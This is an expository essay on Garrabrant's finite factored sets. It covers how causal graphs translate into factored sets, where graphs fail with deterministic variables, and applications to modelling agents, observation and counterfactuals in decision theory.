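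His example has two cells, X and Y. At each step X stays the same and the XOR of X and Y replaces Y. Suppose X starts as 1 with probability 0.2 and Y, independently, with probability 0.1. After one step:

- The second cell is 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.
- Both cells are 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- If the cells were independent, both would be 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052.

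The new pair of cells also identifies each of the four possible runs uniquely, so it is a valid factorization of the set. With that pair as factors, the second cell's later value would be strictly before its initial value. But the new cells are dependent, so the distribution excludes this factorization. The original cells are independent, and with them as factors, the second cell's initial value is strictly before its later value.

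Garrabrant also noted that the XOR of two independent coins has higher entropy than either coin, unless one of the probabilities is 0, 1 or one half. In the example, the entropy of the second cell rises from 0.47 bits to 0.83 bits, while the two cells' joint entropy stays at 1.19 bits. Single cells therefore become less predictable even though the system as a whole doesn't, much as in thermodynamics. He called this a "cute observation" and left its connection to the framework open.

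The example works for one step, but at the next step the second cell returns to its initial value, because taking the XOR with X twice changes nothing. Its value at time 2 is the same variable as its value at time 0, so in the framework's order it is strictly before its value at time 1. Garrabrant anticipated this in general terms when he wrote that any independent events at later times will just represent the state at time 0. The order therefore depends on how a variable derives from the independent cells, and it can differ from the order in time.

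Even if the automaton had already been running before time 0, no cell at an earlier time could be strictly before a cell at time 0, because only constants are strictly before a factor. Variables on both sides of time 0 depend on the cells at that moment, so the order runs outwards from it in both directions. Like the physicist, Garrabrant therefore singles out a special moment, but he identifies it by the independence of its cells rather than by its low entropy. His criterion has the advantage that one can test for independence in data without first deciding which large-scale states count as improbable.

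The test can mislead. If every initial probability is one half, the cells always remain independent, so no moment stands out. cousin_it pointed out that a thermodynamic system that runs long enough becomes a "soup" in which nothing is obviously correlated with anything else. Someone who examined only the final state would find many variables that looked independent, and might mistake them for factors. Garrabrant answered that these would be false positives, but that the independence would be only approximate. That answer is enough for someone who knows the exact distribution, but with a finite sample it may be impossible to tell approximate independence from exact independence.

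### What would settle these disputes

No experiment will decide whether Alice's knowledge comes before Bob's, because once both sides agree on which errors are possible, they agree on the histories and differ only over whether to call the resulting order "time". An experiment could show how well the order substitutes for time or cause. A researcher could simulate systems in which the timing of events and the effects of every intervention are known, infer an order from the results, and count how often it matches the time order and the causal order. Mismatches only among variables that are exact functions of others would support Christiano's view, while mismatches among variables with errors of their own would be much more damaging.

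To account for interventions, defenders of Garrabrant's framework need to define what it means to set an arbitrary partition to a chosen value. The definition would have to agree with Pearl's wherever a causal graph applies, and cover the case where two variables are copies of each other. A Pearlian would still object if the definition required the modeller to list every possible intervention in advance.

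The claim about concepts is easier to test. Someone could generate data from known independent features, record only grue-like mixtures of them, and see whether the method recovers the originals. For physics, the two-cell automaton has only four states, and whether its result holds for large systems is an open question. Settling this would take a theorem stating which reversible rules keep the cells from being independent at any later step, given a typical independent starting state, and for how long. The two-cell rule already fails this condition at the second step, so the theorem would have to treat separately the cases where a system returns to its initial state.

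## Translating causal graphs into factored sets, and where graphs fail

People dispute what "before" means in Garrabrant's framework, but the mathematical relation between the framework and causal graphs is less contested, because a fixed procedure turns any causal graph into a factored set. Translating a factored set into a graph is harder because, when some variables are functions of others, there may be no graph that shows all their independences.

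### Noise variables without a graph

In a comment on *Finite Factored Sets*, Paul Christiano described the framework as a causal model with the graph removed. He pointed out that a graph with N nodes is a model with 2N variables, because each node also has a noise variable (the error term of a structural equation model).

Suppose rain can wet a path, and a wet path can make someone slip. Whether it rains is a function of the first noise variable. Whether the path is wet depends on the rain and a second noise variable, such as whether a pipe is leaking. Whether someone slips depends on the path and a third noise variable, such as the state of their shoes. Substituting each equation into the next makes whether someone slips a function of the three noise variables alone.

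Christiano reads Garrabrant as keeping the independent noise variables and letting each observation be any function of them. A graph restricts these functions. In the example, the noise behind the rain can affect the slip only through the path. Garrabrant drops such restrictions, so he uses histories to define an order instead. In an ordinary causal model, the history of a node is the set of noise variables upstream of it, so his order agrees with the graph's.

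Christiano therefore thought the name "finite factored sets" stressed the wrong thing. He called the difference between sets and variables "basically a red herring", and said he would have understood the framework faster if Garrabrant had presented it with variables. He saw two real changes: a bipartite graph replaces the causal graph, with arrows running only from noise variables to observations, and the arrows can be deterministic. In *Finite Factored Sets: LW transcript with running commentary*, Ramana Kumar similarly noted that the set S isn't important in itself, since one can generate it from the factors. He suggested thinking of a partition as a function that measures something about the world.

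Garrabrant conceded that his surprise at not finding his sequence in the OEIS had influenced the name and the presentation. But he thought the bipartite graph seemed natural only to people comparing the framework with Pearl's. For researchers who learn graphs from data, he might begin in Christiano's way, but would "eventually convert to throwing all the graphs away". He suggested that they disagreed partly because he was interested in uses other than inferring an order from statistics. Christiano agreed that the bipartite graph was natural only as a step from Pearl, and doubted that anything in the framework was a true counterpart of the causal graph.

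Koen Holtman, another commenter, thought the name drew attention to splitting a whole history of the world into separate observables, a step that the usual accounts of Pearl's graphs don't emphasise. Someone who splits the world differently may end up with a very different graph. Holtman wasn't sure the name should stress this step, because Garrabrant also spends a lot of time on an equivalent of the arrows. The 2024 restatement keeps the word "factored" but uses random variables throughout, which is close to what Christiano had asked for.

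### Two variables and eight hidden worlds

Take the graph A → B, where A is whether a gardener waters a seed and B is whether it sprouts. The translation uses three factors, each with the values 0 and 1:

- A, whether the gardener waters the seed
- B₀, whether the seed would sprout without water
- B₁, whether the seed would sprout with water

The three factors give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hidden worlds. An observer sees only A and B, where B equals B₀ if A is 0 and B₁ if A is 1. The function f from hidden worlds to observed outcomes therefore drops the answer to one of the two questions about the seed. Suppose that the gardener waters the seed with probability 0.3, and that it would sprout with probability 0.2 if dry and 0.9 if watered. Each observed outcome then comes from two hidden worlds:

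| Hidden worlds (A, B₀, B₁) | Observed A and B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 001 | not watered, no sprout | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 010, 011 | not watered, sprout | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 100, 110 | watered, no sprout | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| 101, 111 | watered, sprout | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |

The history of A is {A}. The history of B contains all three factors, because changing any one of them can change B. For example, changing A changes B whenever B₀ and B₁ differ. So A is strictly before B, which matches the arrow in the graph.

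According to J Bostock's post *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* (2024), factored sets differ from graphs mainly in that no information may be lost. This is true of the hidden worlds, which record what a watered seed would have done if left dry. That information is lost only when f maps those worlds to outcomes.

Because factors must be independent, the translation adds an assumption that isn't in the graph: whether a seed would sprout dry is independent of whether it would sprout watered. This is implausible, because a vigorous seed is more likely to sprout in either case. A modeller can avoid the assumption by replacing B₀ and B₁ with a single factor that has four values: never sprout, sprout only if watered, sprout only if dry, and always sprout. This is Christiano's one noise variable per node. There are still eight hidden worlds, now factored as 2 × 4, and A is still strictly before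 B. Both versions can produce every possible distribution of A and B, so data on watering and sprouting can't distinguish them. The independence of B₀ and B₁ is a convenience of the construction and shouldn't count as a finding about seeds.

The graph B → A translates into a factored set of the same size, in which B comes before A. This set can also produce every distribution of the two variables, so if the probabilities are in general position, the data don't determine which variable comes first, as in Pearl's method.

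The XOR test finds an order because some factored set models don't come from this translation. In the earlier example, Y was the XOR of X and an independent bit V, so B₀ would be V and B₁ would be its opposite. One factor would therefore determine both responses. A structural equation model can also represent this if it includes the XOR equation, but the graph X → Y alone doesn't specify which function produces Y.

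### The general recipe

For a larger graph, Garrabrant and colleagues use one factor for each node and each combination of values that its parents can take. The factor gives the value the node would have in that case. A node without parents has just one factor. To find the observed outcome in a hidden world, one starts with the nodes that have no parents and works downstream, using the parents' values to choose which factor to read at each node. If ω is a hidden world and p is the combination of values that the parents of node v take in ω, then

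X_v(ω) = ω_(v, p)

Here X_v is the variable at node v, and ω_(v, p) is the entry in ω for node v and combination p.

The translation uses each node's conditional probabilities, given its parents, as the probabilities of the factors. The factored set can produce exactly the distributions that satisfy the graph's Markov condition. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 factors, one for each row of the conditional probability table that the graph already requires.

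If every node has at least two possible values, a node's history contains its own factors and those of all its ancestors. One node is therefore strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. In the comments on his talk, Garrabrant summarised the conversion as d-separation becoming conditional orthogonality and paths becoming time.

We can show how d-separation carries over by extending the seed example to a chain, A → B → C, where C is whether a bird finds the sprout. The factors are A, B₀, B₁, C₀ and C₁, where C₀ and C₁ give the value of C for each value of B. The history of C contains all five, so A and C are not orthogonal. If we learn that the seed sprouted, the history of A becomes A, B₀ and B₁, because whether the seed was watered determines which of B₀ and B₁ must have the value "sprouted". The history of C becomes C₁ alone, so the two histories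 no longer overlap. They also don't overlap if we learn that the seed didn't sprout. A and C are therefore orthogonal given B, which matches d-separation for a chain.

Adding an arrow from A to C would leave the order unchanged, with A before B and B before C. But C would then need four factors, one for each combination of A and B, and C would still depend on A given B. The order alone therefore doesn't show whether one variable influences another directly, but the conditional orthogonalities do.

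### Factored space models

In a 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues make this construction part of a general theory. They accept that graphs are powerful when the relevant variables are known and all belong to the same level of abstraction, but they are interested in cases where the data might be the pixels of an image while the causes are the positions of objects. A position is a deterministic function of the pixels, and there may be further levels above it, such as whether two objects are touching.

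A factored space is a product of sets, one for each factor, and a variable is a function on that product. The paper calls a variable derived when it is a deterministic function of others. Most of its other concepts correspond to those of 2021:

| 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|
| partition | random variable |
| an event splits across a set of factors and the rest | the set of factors disintegrates the event |
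| orthogonal given Z | structurally independent given Z |
| factored set model | factored space model |

The definition of history carries over unchanged. The main theorem generalises the fundamental theorem of 2021, with structural independence in place of conditional orthogonality. The classical result about d-separation follows from it in three steps:

1. The recipe turns the graph into a factored space whose distributions, as seen by the observer, are exactly those that satisfy the graph's Markov condition.
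2. For variables that are nodes of the graph, d-separation and structural independence coincide.
3. By the theorem, two nodes are therefore d-separated by a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given that third node in every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition. The same argument works for sets of nodes.

The second step requires a proof about paths, because histories are defined without reference to paths. The theorem also applies to variables that have no node in the graph. In the chain from the gardener to the bird, let K be how many of A and B are true. Given B, K depends only on A, so it is structurally independent of C. Adding a node for K would introduce a deterministic relation that d-separation can't fully represent.

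### A vector, its mean and a noisy effect

Garrabrant and colleagues show how causal graphs fail with a vector, its mean and a noisy effect of the mean. For example, suppose a greenhouse has two halves, and the temperature in each is either 10 or 20 degrees. V is the pair of temperatures and M is their mean, which can be 10, 15 or 20. A vent opens with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 depending on the mean, and E is whether it opens.

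These variables have two conditional independences:

- V is independent of E given M, because the vent responds only to the mean.
- M is independent of E given V, because anyone who knows both temperatures already knows their mean.

Without conditioning, E depends on both V and M. Suppose that some graph with these three nodes were a perfect map. Then:

1. No arrow could join V and E, because nothing separates two nodes that an arrow joins, and M separates V from E.
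2. No arrow could join M and E, because V separates them.
3. E would have no arrows at all, so it would be independent of both V and M. But the vent opens more often when the greenhouse is warm.

So no graph is a perfect map of these variables, just as none was for the four variables in Garrabrant's three-bit example. This is also another case in which the intersection axiom doesn't hold. The failure doesn't depend on special probabilities, so assuming general position doesn't remove it.

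A causal graph can represent only one of these independences. The chain V → M → E implies that V is irrelevant to the vent given the mean, but not that the mean is irrelevant given V. The fork M ← V → E implies only the second independence. Both graphs satisfy the Markov condition but violate faithfulness. The mean affects the vent directly in the chain, and the pair of temperatures does in the fork.

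A factored space model can represent both independences. If the two temperatures are independent, it has five factors: the temperature of each half, and whether the vent would open at a mean of 10, 15 or 20 degrees. There are 2⁵ = 32 hidden worlds and eight observed outcomes. V and M both have the two temperatures as their history, while the history of E contains all five factors. Conditioning then gives these results:

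| What we learn | History of V | History of M | History of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 10 | empty | empty | vent's response at 10 |
| M = 15 | both temperatures | empty | vent's response at 15 |
| M = 20 | empty | empty | vent's response at 20 |
| the value of V | empty | empty | vent's response at the resulting mean |

In every row, the history of E shares no factor with the histories of V and M, so both independences hold. In the model, V and M are also strictly before E. V and M have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other. If the two temperatures were correlated, the modeller could replace their two factors with a single four-valued factor and reach the same conclusions.

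### Marking the deterministic nodes

Long before finite factored sets were introduced in 2021, Geiger, Verma and Pearl extended d-separation to graphs in which some nodes are marked as deterministic functions of their parents. They called the extended rule D-separation, with a capital D. A node counts as known if it is in the conditioning set, or if it is marked and all its parents are known. A known node blocks every path it lies on, including paths that start or end at it, unless it is a collider on that path.

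This is enough to capture both independences among the three greenhouse variables. We mark M as deterministic in the chain V → M → E. The mean M then counts as known given V, so by the rule, M and E are independent given V. Conditioning on M blocks the path from V to E as usual, so V and E are independent given M.

Garrabrant and colleagues argue that D-separation still doesn't solve the general problem. It fails in the greenhouse if we list the separate temperatures, T₁ and T₂, alongside the full record V. Assume again that the two temperatures are independent. They are also independent given V, because V determines both. V depends on each temperature, whether or not one knows the other. Now suppose that some marked graph shows exactly these facts:

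1. Arrows must join V to T₁ and to T₂, because no set of the remaining variables separates either pair. No arrow joins T₁ and T₂, which are independent.
2. Both arrows must point into V. Otherwise the path through V would be a chain or a fork, and T₁ and T₂ would be dependent without conditioning.
3. V is therefore a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path between T₁ and T₂. The rule then reports a dependence that doesn't exist.

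The marks can't prevent this, because they can show that T₁ and T₂ determine V but not that V also determines T₁ and T₂. If V recorded only whether at least one half was warm, it would behave like the bell that rings for either of two coins, and the temperatures would be dependent given V. The graph and the marks are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only them can be right about both. Histories differ between the two cases because they depend on the function that determines V. Given the full record, both temperatures have an empty history, whereas given only that at least one half is warm, their histories overlap.

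A modeller could fix this example by giving the rule a list of all the sets of variables that determine others, which would include the fact that V determines both temperatures. But this adds information about the functions, which a factored space model includes from the start. A simpler fix is to remove V from the graph, since it adds nothing to the two temperatures. This works well if the modeller already knows which variables are redundant, but with the pixels of an image, finding the useful functions may be the whole task.

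If graphs could have deterministic nodes, both frameworks could represent the same distributions, but Christiano thought it would become hard to say much in Pearl's. Every observation might be a function of independent hidden variables, with no observation causing any other, and he found this a natural view of the real world. He had assumed that d-separation would still work for such models until Garrabrant pointed out that it doesn't. Christiano concluded that histories were the most natural way to recover something like causal structure, but said he would change his mind if someone found a case where the definitions felt wrong or offered an equally compelling alternative.

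### A separate graph for each level

Another answer, from research on causal abstraction, is to give each level of description its own graph and link the levels with a map, rather than put a vector and its mean in one model. In the greenhouse, the detailed graph would be T₁ → E ← T₂ and the coarse graph M → E. The map would send each pair of temperatures to its mean and leave the state of the vent unchanged. Neither graph contains a variable that is a function of the others, so the problem with perfect maps doesn't arise.

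The map has to be consistent with interventions. Suppose someone heats the first half of the greenhouse from 10 to 20 degrees while the second half stays at 10. We could work out the effect on the vent in the detailed model and then translate the result, or we could first translate the change, as setting the mean to 15, and then work out the effect in the coarse model. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if both methods always give the same answer. They do here, because the vent opens with probability 0.5 at a mean of 15, whichever half is warm.

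If the vent's sensor is moved into the first half, the vent opens with probability 0.8 if only that half is warm and 0.2 if only the other half is. Setting the mean to 15 no longer has a definite effect, because the effect depends on which half is heated. The coarse graph therefore fails the test, which shows that the mean is the wrong variable for predicting the vent. The same problem appears in a factored space model, where V and E are no longer structurally independent given M. *Finite Factored Sets* lists "Conditional Orthogonality as Abstraction Desideratum" among the applications Garrabrant planned.

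Neither graph can show by d-separation that, given the mean M, the temperature of the first half T₁ is irrelevant to the vent E, because the detailed graph has no node for M and the coarse graph has none for T₁. One can calculate this from the detailed distribution and the map, but not from the graphs alone. A factored space model represents all three variables together, and one can derive from it both that the statement is true and that T₁ is strictly before M.

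Causal abstraction handles interventions better because each level has its own equations. A modeller can replace an equation to represent someone propping the vent open by hand, whereas a factored space model must already include that possibility, as with the battery in the lamp example.

Causal abstraction can also tolerate small errors. If the vent opened with probability 0.51 when only the first half was warm and 0.49 when only the second was, the mean would still be useful for predicting it. A researcher could measure the difference between the coarse and detailed models' predictions and accept it. Structural independence is exact, so a difference of 0.02 puts the two temperatures into the history of E given a mean of 15, just as a difference of 0.6 would. Real systems rarely have exact summaries, so using factored spaces to find good abstractions would require an approximate version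 of the definition.

Both approaches also require a choice that the mathematics doesn't determine. In causal abstraction, researchers must decide which maps between levels are acceptable. Suppose a researcher claims that a neural network computes some coarse quantity. If the network's state still contains its entire input, a sufficiently complicated map could compute that quantity from the input even if the network doesn't. Allowing only simple maps avoids this, but the researcher then has to explain why causes should be simple functions of the detailed state. In a factored space model, the corresponding choice is which factors to use. Garrabrant hopes to infer them from independences, as in the example of blue and grue.

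## Using factored sets to describe agents

In his talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant said he cared more about using factored sets to model situations than about inferring order from data, which he had focused on because it is concrete. He hoped factored sets could replace the graphs researchers draw to show how an agent interacts with its surroundings. He told Filan that he didn't plan to use probability much in this work.

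### Choices that depend on their own effects

A woman who drives to a shop because she expects to eat dinner as a result seems to create the same kind of loop as the Go player who chooses a move by predicting its outcome. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), a post that introduced the framework, Garrabrant wrote that "agency is time travel" because an agent is a mechanism through which the future affects the past.

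The post takes its hardest examples from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that a person will take that box alone and leave a second box that holds a small sum. The predictor fills the closed box before the person chooses, yet the choice seems to determine what is in it. In another example, two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. The proofs succeed, so each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's.

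Garrabrant hoped to remove such loops by placing the coarse and detailed versions of a thing at different points in the order. The woman's rough model of the dinner comes before the drive, which comes before the dinner itself. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the choice comes before the box is filled. For the two programs, a proof of cooperation comes before the full record of what each program computes.

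This is awkward to represent in a graph. A coarse variable is a function of the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to coarse, but all three examples need the opposite order. A modeller could put the coarse node first, but she could then also add a second copy of it after the detailed node and, since the copies always agree, swap the two. In a factored set, the copies are one variable, and it never comes strictly after the detailed one.

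We can check this with the example of the drive to the shop. Suppose the factors are whether the shop is open, whether the woman is hungry, and which meal is on the shelf. She looks up the opening hours and drives if the shop is open and she is hungry. The full record of the evening includes whether the shop was open, whether she drove, and what she ate.

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Whether the shop is open | open |
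| Whether she drives | open, hungry |
| Full record of the evening | open, hungry, meal |

Each variable is strictly before the next, and the first is a coarse version of the last. Part of the outcome therefore comes before the decision without creating a loop.

However, the prediction "I will eat dinner from the shop tonight" isn't strictly before the drive. She eats that dinner if and only if she drives, so the two are the same variable. The framework removes this loop by merging the foreseen effect with the decision, and it doesn't represent that she drives to get the dinner.

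Garrabrant accepted a similar merger when Filan asked him what the prediction in Newcomb's problem leaves out. He replied that if the predictor is perfect, the prediction and the choice are one variable, and the problem only feels like a loop because logical time and physical time run in different directions. He thought different levels of detail were necessary in the harder case of a person who can simulate the predictor and learn what it predicts about her. She could then do the opposite. A complete record of her computation also can't fit inside that computation, so anything she learns about her own choice must be less detailed than the choice itself.

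### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant had already developed a theory of agents that does not use histories. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a set of options for an agent, a set of states of the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair. A frame is thus a table like those in decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) had noted in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models cleanly separate the agent from its environment. A frame keeps this separation, but the same set of worlds can have many frames, each with a different boundary between agent and environment.

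The definitions of control and observation appear in slides with the same title, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020). Their main example is an agent that may carry an umbrella:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

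An agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. It controls the set if it can do both. With only the first two rows, the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella. This is a strict standard. If we add a column in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born, every row has the same world in that column. The agent then controls nothing, because no choice guarantees either that it carries an umbrella or that it lives without one.

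An agent observes a set of worlds if, for any two rows, there is a row that gives the same results as the first whenever the resulting world is in the set, and the same results as the second otherwise. The agent observes rain if it has all four rows, but not if it has only the first two, because then it can't choose to carry the umbrella in rain and leave it at home in sun. The rows can therefore be whole policies, and Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) describes them as ways the agent can choose to be, rather than as actions.

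If the environment has at least one state, no agent can both control and observe the same set of worlds. When an agent observes a set, each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside it, so the agent's choice of row doesn't affect whether the resulting world is in the set.

The theory also defines two basic kinds of subagent. Suppose a driver can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she becomes an additive subagent of her earlier self, with the same environment but fewer options. In a two-person team, each member is a multiplicative subagent. The team's options are pairs of individual options, and each member is part of the other's environment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation combines these two kinds. The larger agent first makes a commitment, and the subagent is then one member of the resulting team.

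### A successor to the table

Garrabrant told Filan that he finished this work unsatisfied. A frame assumes that one can change the agent's option without changing the environment's state, and he wanted to know what that assumption consisted of. Trying to answer this led him to orthogonality. He also thought Cartesian frames mostly failed to capture time.

A factored set model with two factors is almost the same as a frame. One factor is the agent's option, the other is the environment's state, and the function f gives the resulting world. As Garrabrant points out, the only difference is that the model doesn't record which factor is the agent. If one frame is a multiplicative subagent of another, a model with three factors can represent both. The factors are the subagent, the rest of the team it belongs to, and the environment.

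He also proposed a more general definition to Filan. Let W be a variable that records the features of the world we care about. C is a subagent of D if C is orthogonal to W given D. Suppose a team argues in private and affects the world only through its published decisions. Given those decisions, what one member said in private gives no further information about W, so that member is a subagent of the team.

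But orthogonality is symmetric, so the world is equally a subagent of the team with respect to the member. Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would fix this. Garrabrant said it could, but he was trying to avoid having to decide what counts as an agent. He said he felt more confused about how to define agents than before he had factored sets. His favourite definition had been time travel, but his new theory of time left little room for it.

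### Observing a coin

Garrabrant's paper on temporal inference defines observation without a table. Let A be the agent's choice, X the variable it might observe, and W the features of the world it cares about. A observes X with respect to W if three conditions hold:

1. A is orthogonal to X.
2. A is the common refinement of several variables, one for each value of X.
3. The variable for each value x is orthogonal to W given that X does not have the value x.

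The variable for x is the part of the choice that the agent reserves for x. The third condition requires this part to make no difference in any other case.

Suppose first that an agent simply picks which hand to raise, left or right, and somebody tosses a coin. The factors are the hand and the coin, and W records both. The hand is orthogonal to the coin, so the first condition holds. For the second, we need one variable for heads and one for tails whose common refinement is the hand. Since the hand has only two values, at least one of those variables must be the hand itself. If it is the variable for heads, the third condition requires the hand to be orthogonal to W given tails. But W records the hand, so the two share a factor and are not orthogonal. If it is the variable for tails, the same problem arises given heads, so the agent doesn't observe the coin.

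Now suppose the agent picks a policy, consisting of a hand to raise after heads and a hand to raise after tails. There are three factors: the heads instruction, the tails instruction and the coin. W again records the coin and the hand that goes up. The choice A is the pair of instructions, which has four values and is orthogonal to the coin. Conditioning gives these histories:

| Coin | History of heads instruction | History of tails instruction | History of W |
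|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads instruction | tails instruction | heads instruction |
| tails | heads instruction | tails instruction | tails instruction |

The heads instruction is orthogonal to W given tails, and the tails instruction is orthogonal to W given heads. All three conditions hold, so the agent observes the coin. The raised hand doesn't observe anything here, because it depends on the coin, which violates the first condition.

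Garrabrant interprets an agent as observing an event if it can safely assume that the event holds. He uses this to explain two puzzles in which a person sees something but doesn't observe it in this sense, because she would go wrong by treating it as fixed. In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the box is transparent, but its contents depend on a prediction of the person's choice, so the first condition fails. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. After tails it asks a person for money, and after heads it pays her, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. Her response to tails therefore matters even when the coin lands heads, so the third condition fails.

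The definition departs from the ordinary meaning of "observe". Suppose the agent's prize depends on which hand it raised if the coin lands heads, but not if it lands tails. If W records only the coin and the prize, an agent that picks a hand without looking at the coin still counts as observing it. The definition allows the agent's whole choice to be the variable for heads and a constant to be the variable for tails. The agent can safely assume heads, as Garrabrant's reading requires, even though it hasn't looked at the coin.

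Things that aren't agents can also meet the definition. In the earlier gardener example, the seed has one response to being left dry and another to being watered. These two responses satisfy all three conditions, so by this definition the seed observes whether the gardener waters it. Garrabrant told Filan that he considered it useful for his definitions to apply to variables that nobody would call agents.

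More seriously, the result depends on how the modeller factors the policy. If the policy is one factor with four values, every variable that depends on it has the whole factor in its history. The heads instruction is then not orthogonal to W given tails, so the agent no longer observes the coin. The same happens with the four-row umbrella table. The agent observes rain in the frame, but not in the obvious translation into two factors. To preserve the observation, the modeller has to split the policy into separate responses to rain and sun.

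If factors represent independent sources of randomness, this excludes anyone whose responses to heads and tails are related, such as a person who tends to raise her left hand whatever happens. Garrabrant could reply that factors in a model of an agent need not represent probabilities, only what we can imagine changing separately. But then a modeller must assume that the agent can change its response to heads without changing its response to tails, and that assumption already includes much of what it means to observe the coin.

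### Counterfactuals

There can be several ways to set a variable that isn't a factor, as with the XOR of two bits earlier. Garrabrant therefore calls a variable counterfactable if its value determines the values of all the factors in its history, so that there is only one way to set it to a given value.

Few variables meet this standard, so he also defined a weaker version relative to W, which he developed further in a November 2022 post about events. An event E is counterfactable relative to W if every variable that comes before E, in the framework's sense, is orthogonal to W given E. Once we know that E holds, learning how it came about gives us no more information about what we care about.

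In the example of the gardener, the seed and the bird, A is whether the gardener waters the seed, B₀ and B₁ are whether it would sprout if dry or watered, and C₁ is whether a bird would find the sprout. Suppose the gardener didn't water the seed and it didn't sprout. We can ask whether the bird would have found it if it had sprouted. Four combinations of A, B₀ and B₁ make the seed sprout, and in all of them the answer is C₁, so the event "the seed sprouts" is counterfactable relative to the bird. We can also ask whether the gardener would have watered the seed if it had sprouted. The answer is yes in two of the four combinations and no in the other two, so the event isn't counterfactable relative to watering.

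Garrabrant's remedy is to replace such an event with a more specific one that is counterfactable and depends on no additional factors. He showed that two standard theories of decision do this in different ways. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it is evidence for, while causal decision theory judges it by what it brings about:

- The evidential method chooses among the four combinations using their probabilities given that the seed sprouts. With the earlier numbers, the chance that the gardener watered it rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66.
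- The causal method makes the seed sprout whatever the gardener does, by setting both B₀ and B₁ to 1. The chance of watering stays at 0.3.

If all of an agent's options are counterfactable and it makes no observations, both theories recommend the same choice. Otherwise, Garrabrant thinks both pick the wrong event. In a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike, part of one player's reasoning also occurs in the other, and part is unique to her. He thinks that finding the right counterfactual requires looking at how she reaches her decision, and that the answer won't lie at either extreme.

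The framework lacked a counterpart to Pearl's interventions, and the causal method partly supplies one. It gives Pearl's answer for the seed, but it works only for events that set nodes of a causal graph, and only if the modeller still has that graph. The factored set alone gives no reason to set B₀ and B₁ to 1 rather than make the seed sprout in another way.

A commenter on the post doubted that the definition would apply to real events, because their histories include almost everything that has happened on Earth. To be counterfactable, an event would have to specify nearly the whole state of the world. Garrabrant suggested conditioning on what had happened up to some point, using a coarser model, or treating counterfactability as a matter of degree. The first two fit the existing definitions, but the third would need a measure of approximate orthogonality, which the framework doesn't have.

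The post also applies the idea to machine learning. A system may compute something that people care about but leave it out of its output, so the output doesn't screen off its own history. Garrabrant proposed adding notes to the output until it does. Another commenter pointed out that a full record of the computation would meet this requirement, but that people might not know how to find signs of deception in it. Garrabrant agreed and said that people's understanding of the output is what has to screen off the history.

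### What came of the 2021 list

In his talk, Garrabrant listed eight applications to embedded agency. They have reached very different stages:

| Application | What he produced |
|---|---|
| Observation | a definition, applied to two thought experiments |
| Counterfactability | definitions in 2021 and a longer treatment in 2022 |
| Successor to Cartesian frames | translations of some concepts |
| Causal loops | an informal account |
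| Conditional time | a definition |
| Logical causality | a proposal |
| Orthogonality as a simplifying assumption | an informal example |
| Abstraction | a criterion in 2021, and a general theory of variables at different levels, with colleagues, in 2024 |

Conditional time compares conditional histories instead of histories, so X is strictly before Y given E if h(X|E) is a proper subset of h(Y|E). Garrabrant wrote that it wasn't clear whether conditional time had any important philosophical meaning. He told Filan he had a "vague hope" that it could rescue his definition of agency, if agents turned out to be places where different notions of time conflict.

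Such disagreements also occur without agents. Suppose a switch determines whether a screen shows the results of two coin tosses or only the first. The history of the pair of results consists of the two tosses, and the screen's history contains both tosses and the switch, so the pair is strictly before the screen. But given that the switch is set to show only the first result, the screen's history is just the first toss, so the screen is strictly before the pair. Garrabrant would need a further condition to distinguish an agent from a screen.

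Logical causality is the idea that some mathematical facts come before others. Garrabrant wanted to infer their order from the probabilities that logical induction assigns to sentences, but the problem with probabilities of one half still prevents this. To illustrate simplifying assumptions, he gave the example of an agent that sees a coin land heads and assumes that its decision makes no difference in worlds where the coin landed tails, even if this is only approximately true. For abstraction, he proposed that a simple variable is a good summary of a complicated one if it screens off the complicated one from everything the agent cares about. The 2024 theory can express that condition, but its main results concern variables in general, not agents.

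According to the sequence page for *Finite Factored Sets*, future writing will explore embedded agency. Garrabrant's only post from after 2021 under LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* tag is the one on counterfactability.

### The case for keeping graphs

Other researchers model agents with causal graphs or influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special nodes for the agent's decisions and goals. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides, so there is an arrow from the coin to the hand exactly when the agent can see the coin. This is simpler than Garrabrant's three conditions. It also works for agents whose responses to heads and tails are related, and it doesn't count an agent that never looks as an observer.

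Someone who uses graphs can also deny that the drive to the shop creates a loop. The woman's expectation of dinner comes from the opening hours, so the arrows run from the hours to her expectation, then to the drive and the dinner. Another arrow runs straight from the hours to the dinner, because the hours also affect whether she eats. Graph users can draw Newcomb's problem the same way, with a node for the person's disposition that influences both the prediction and the choice.

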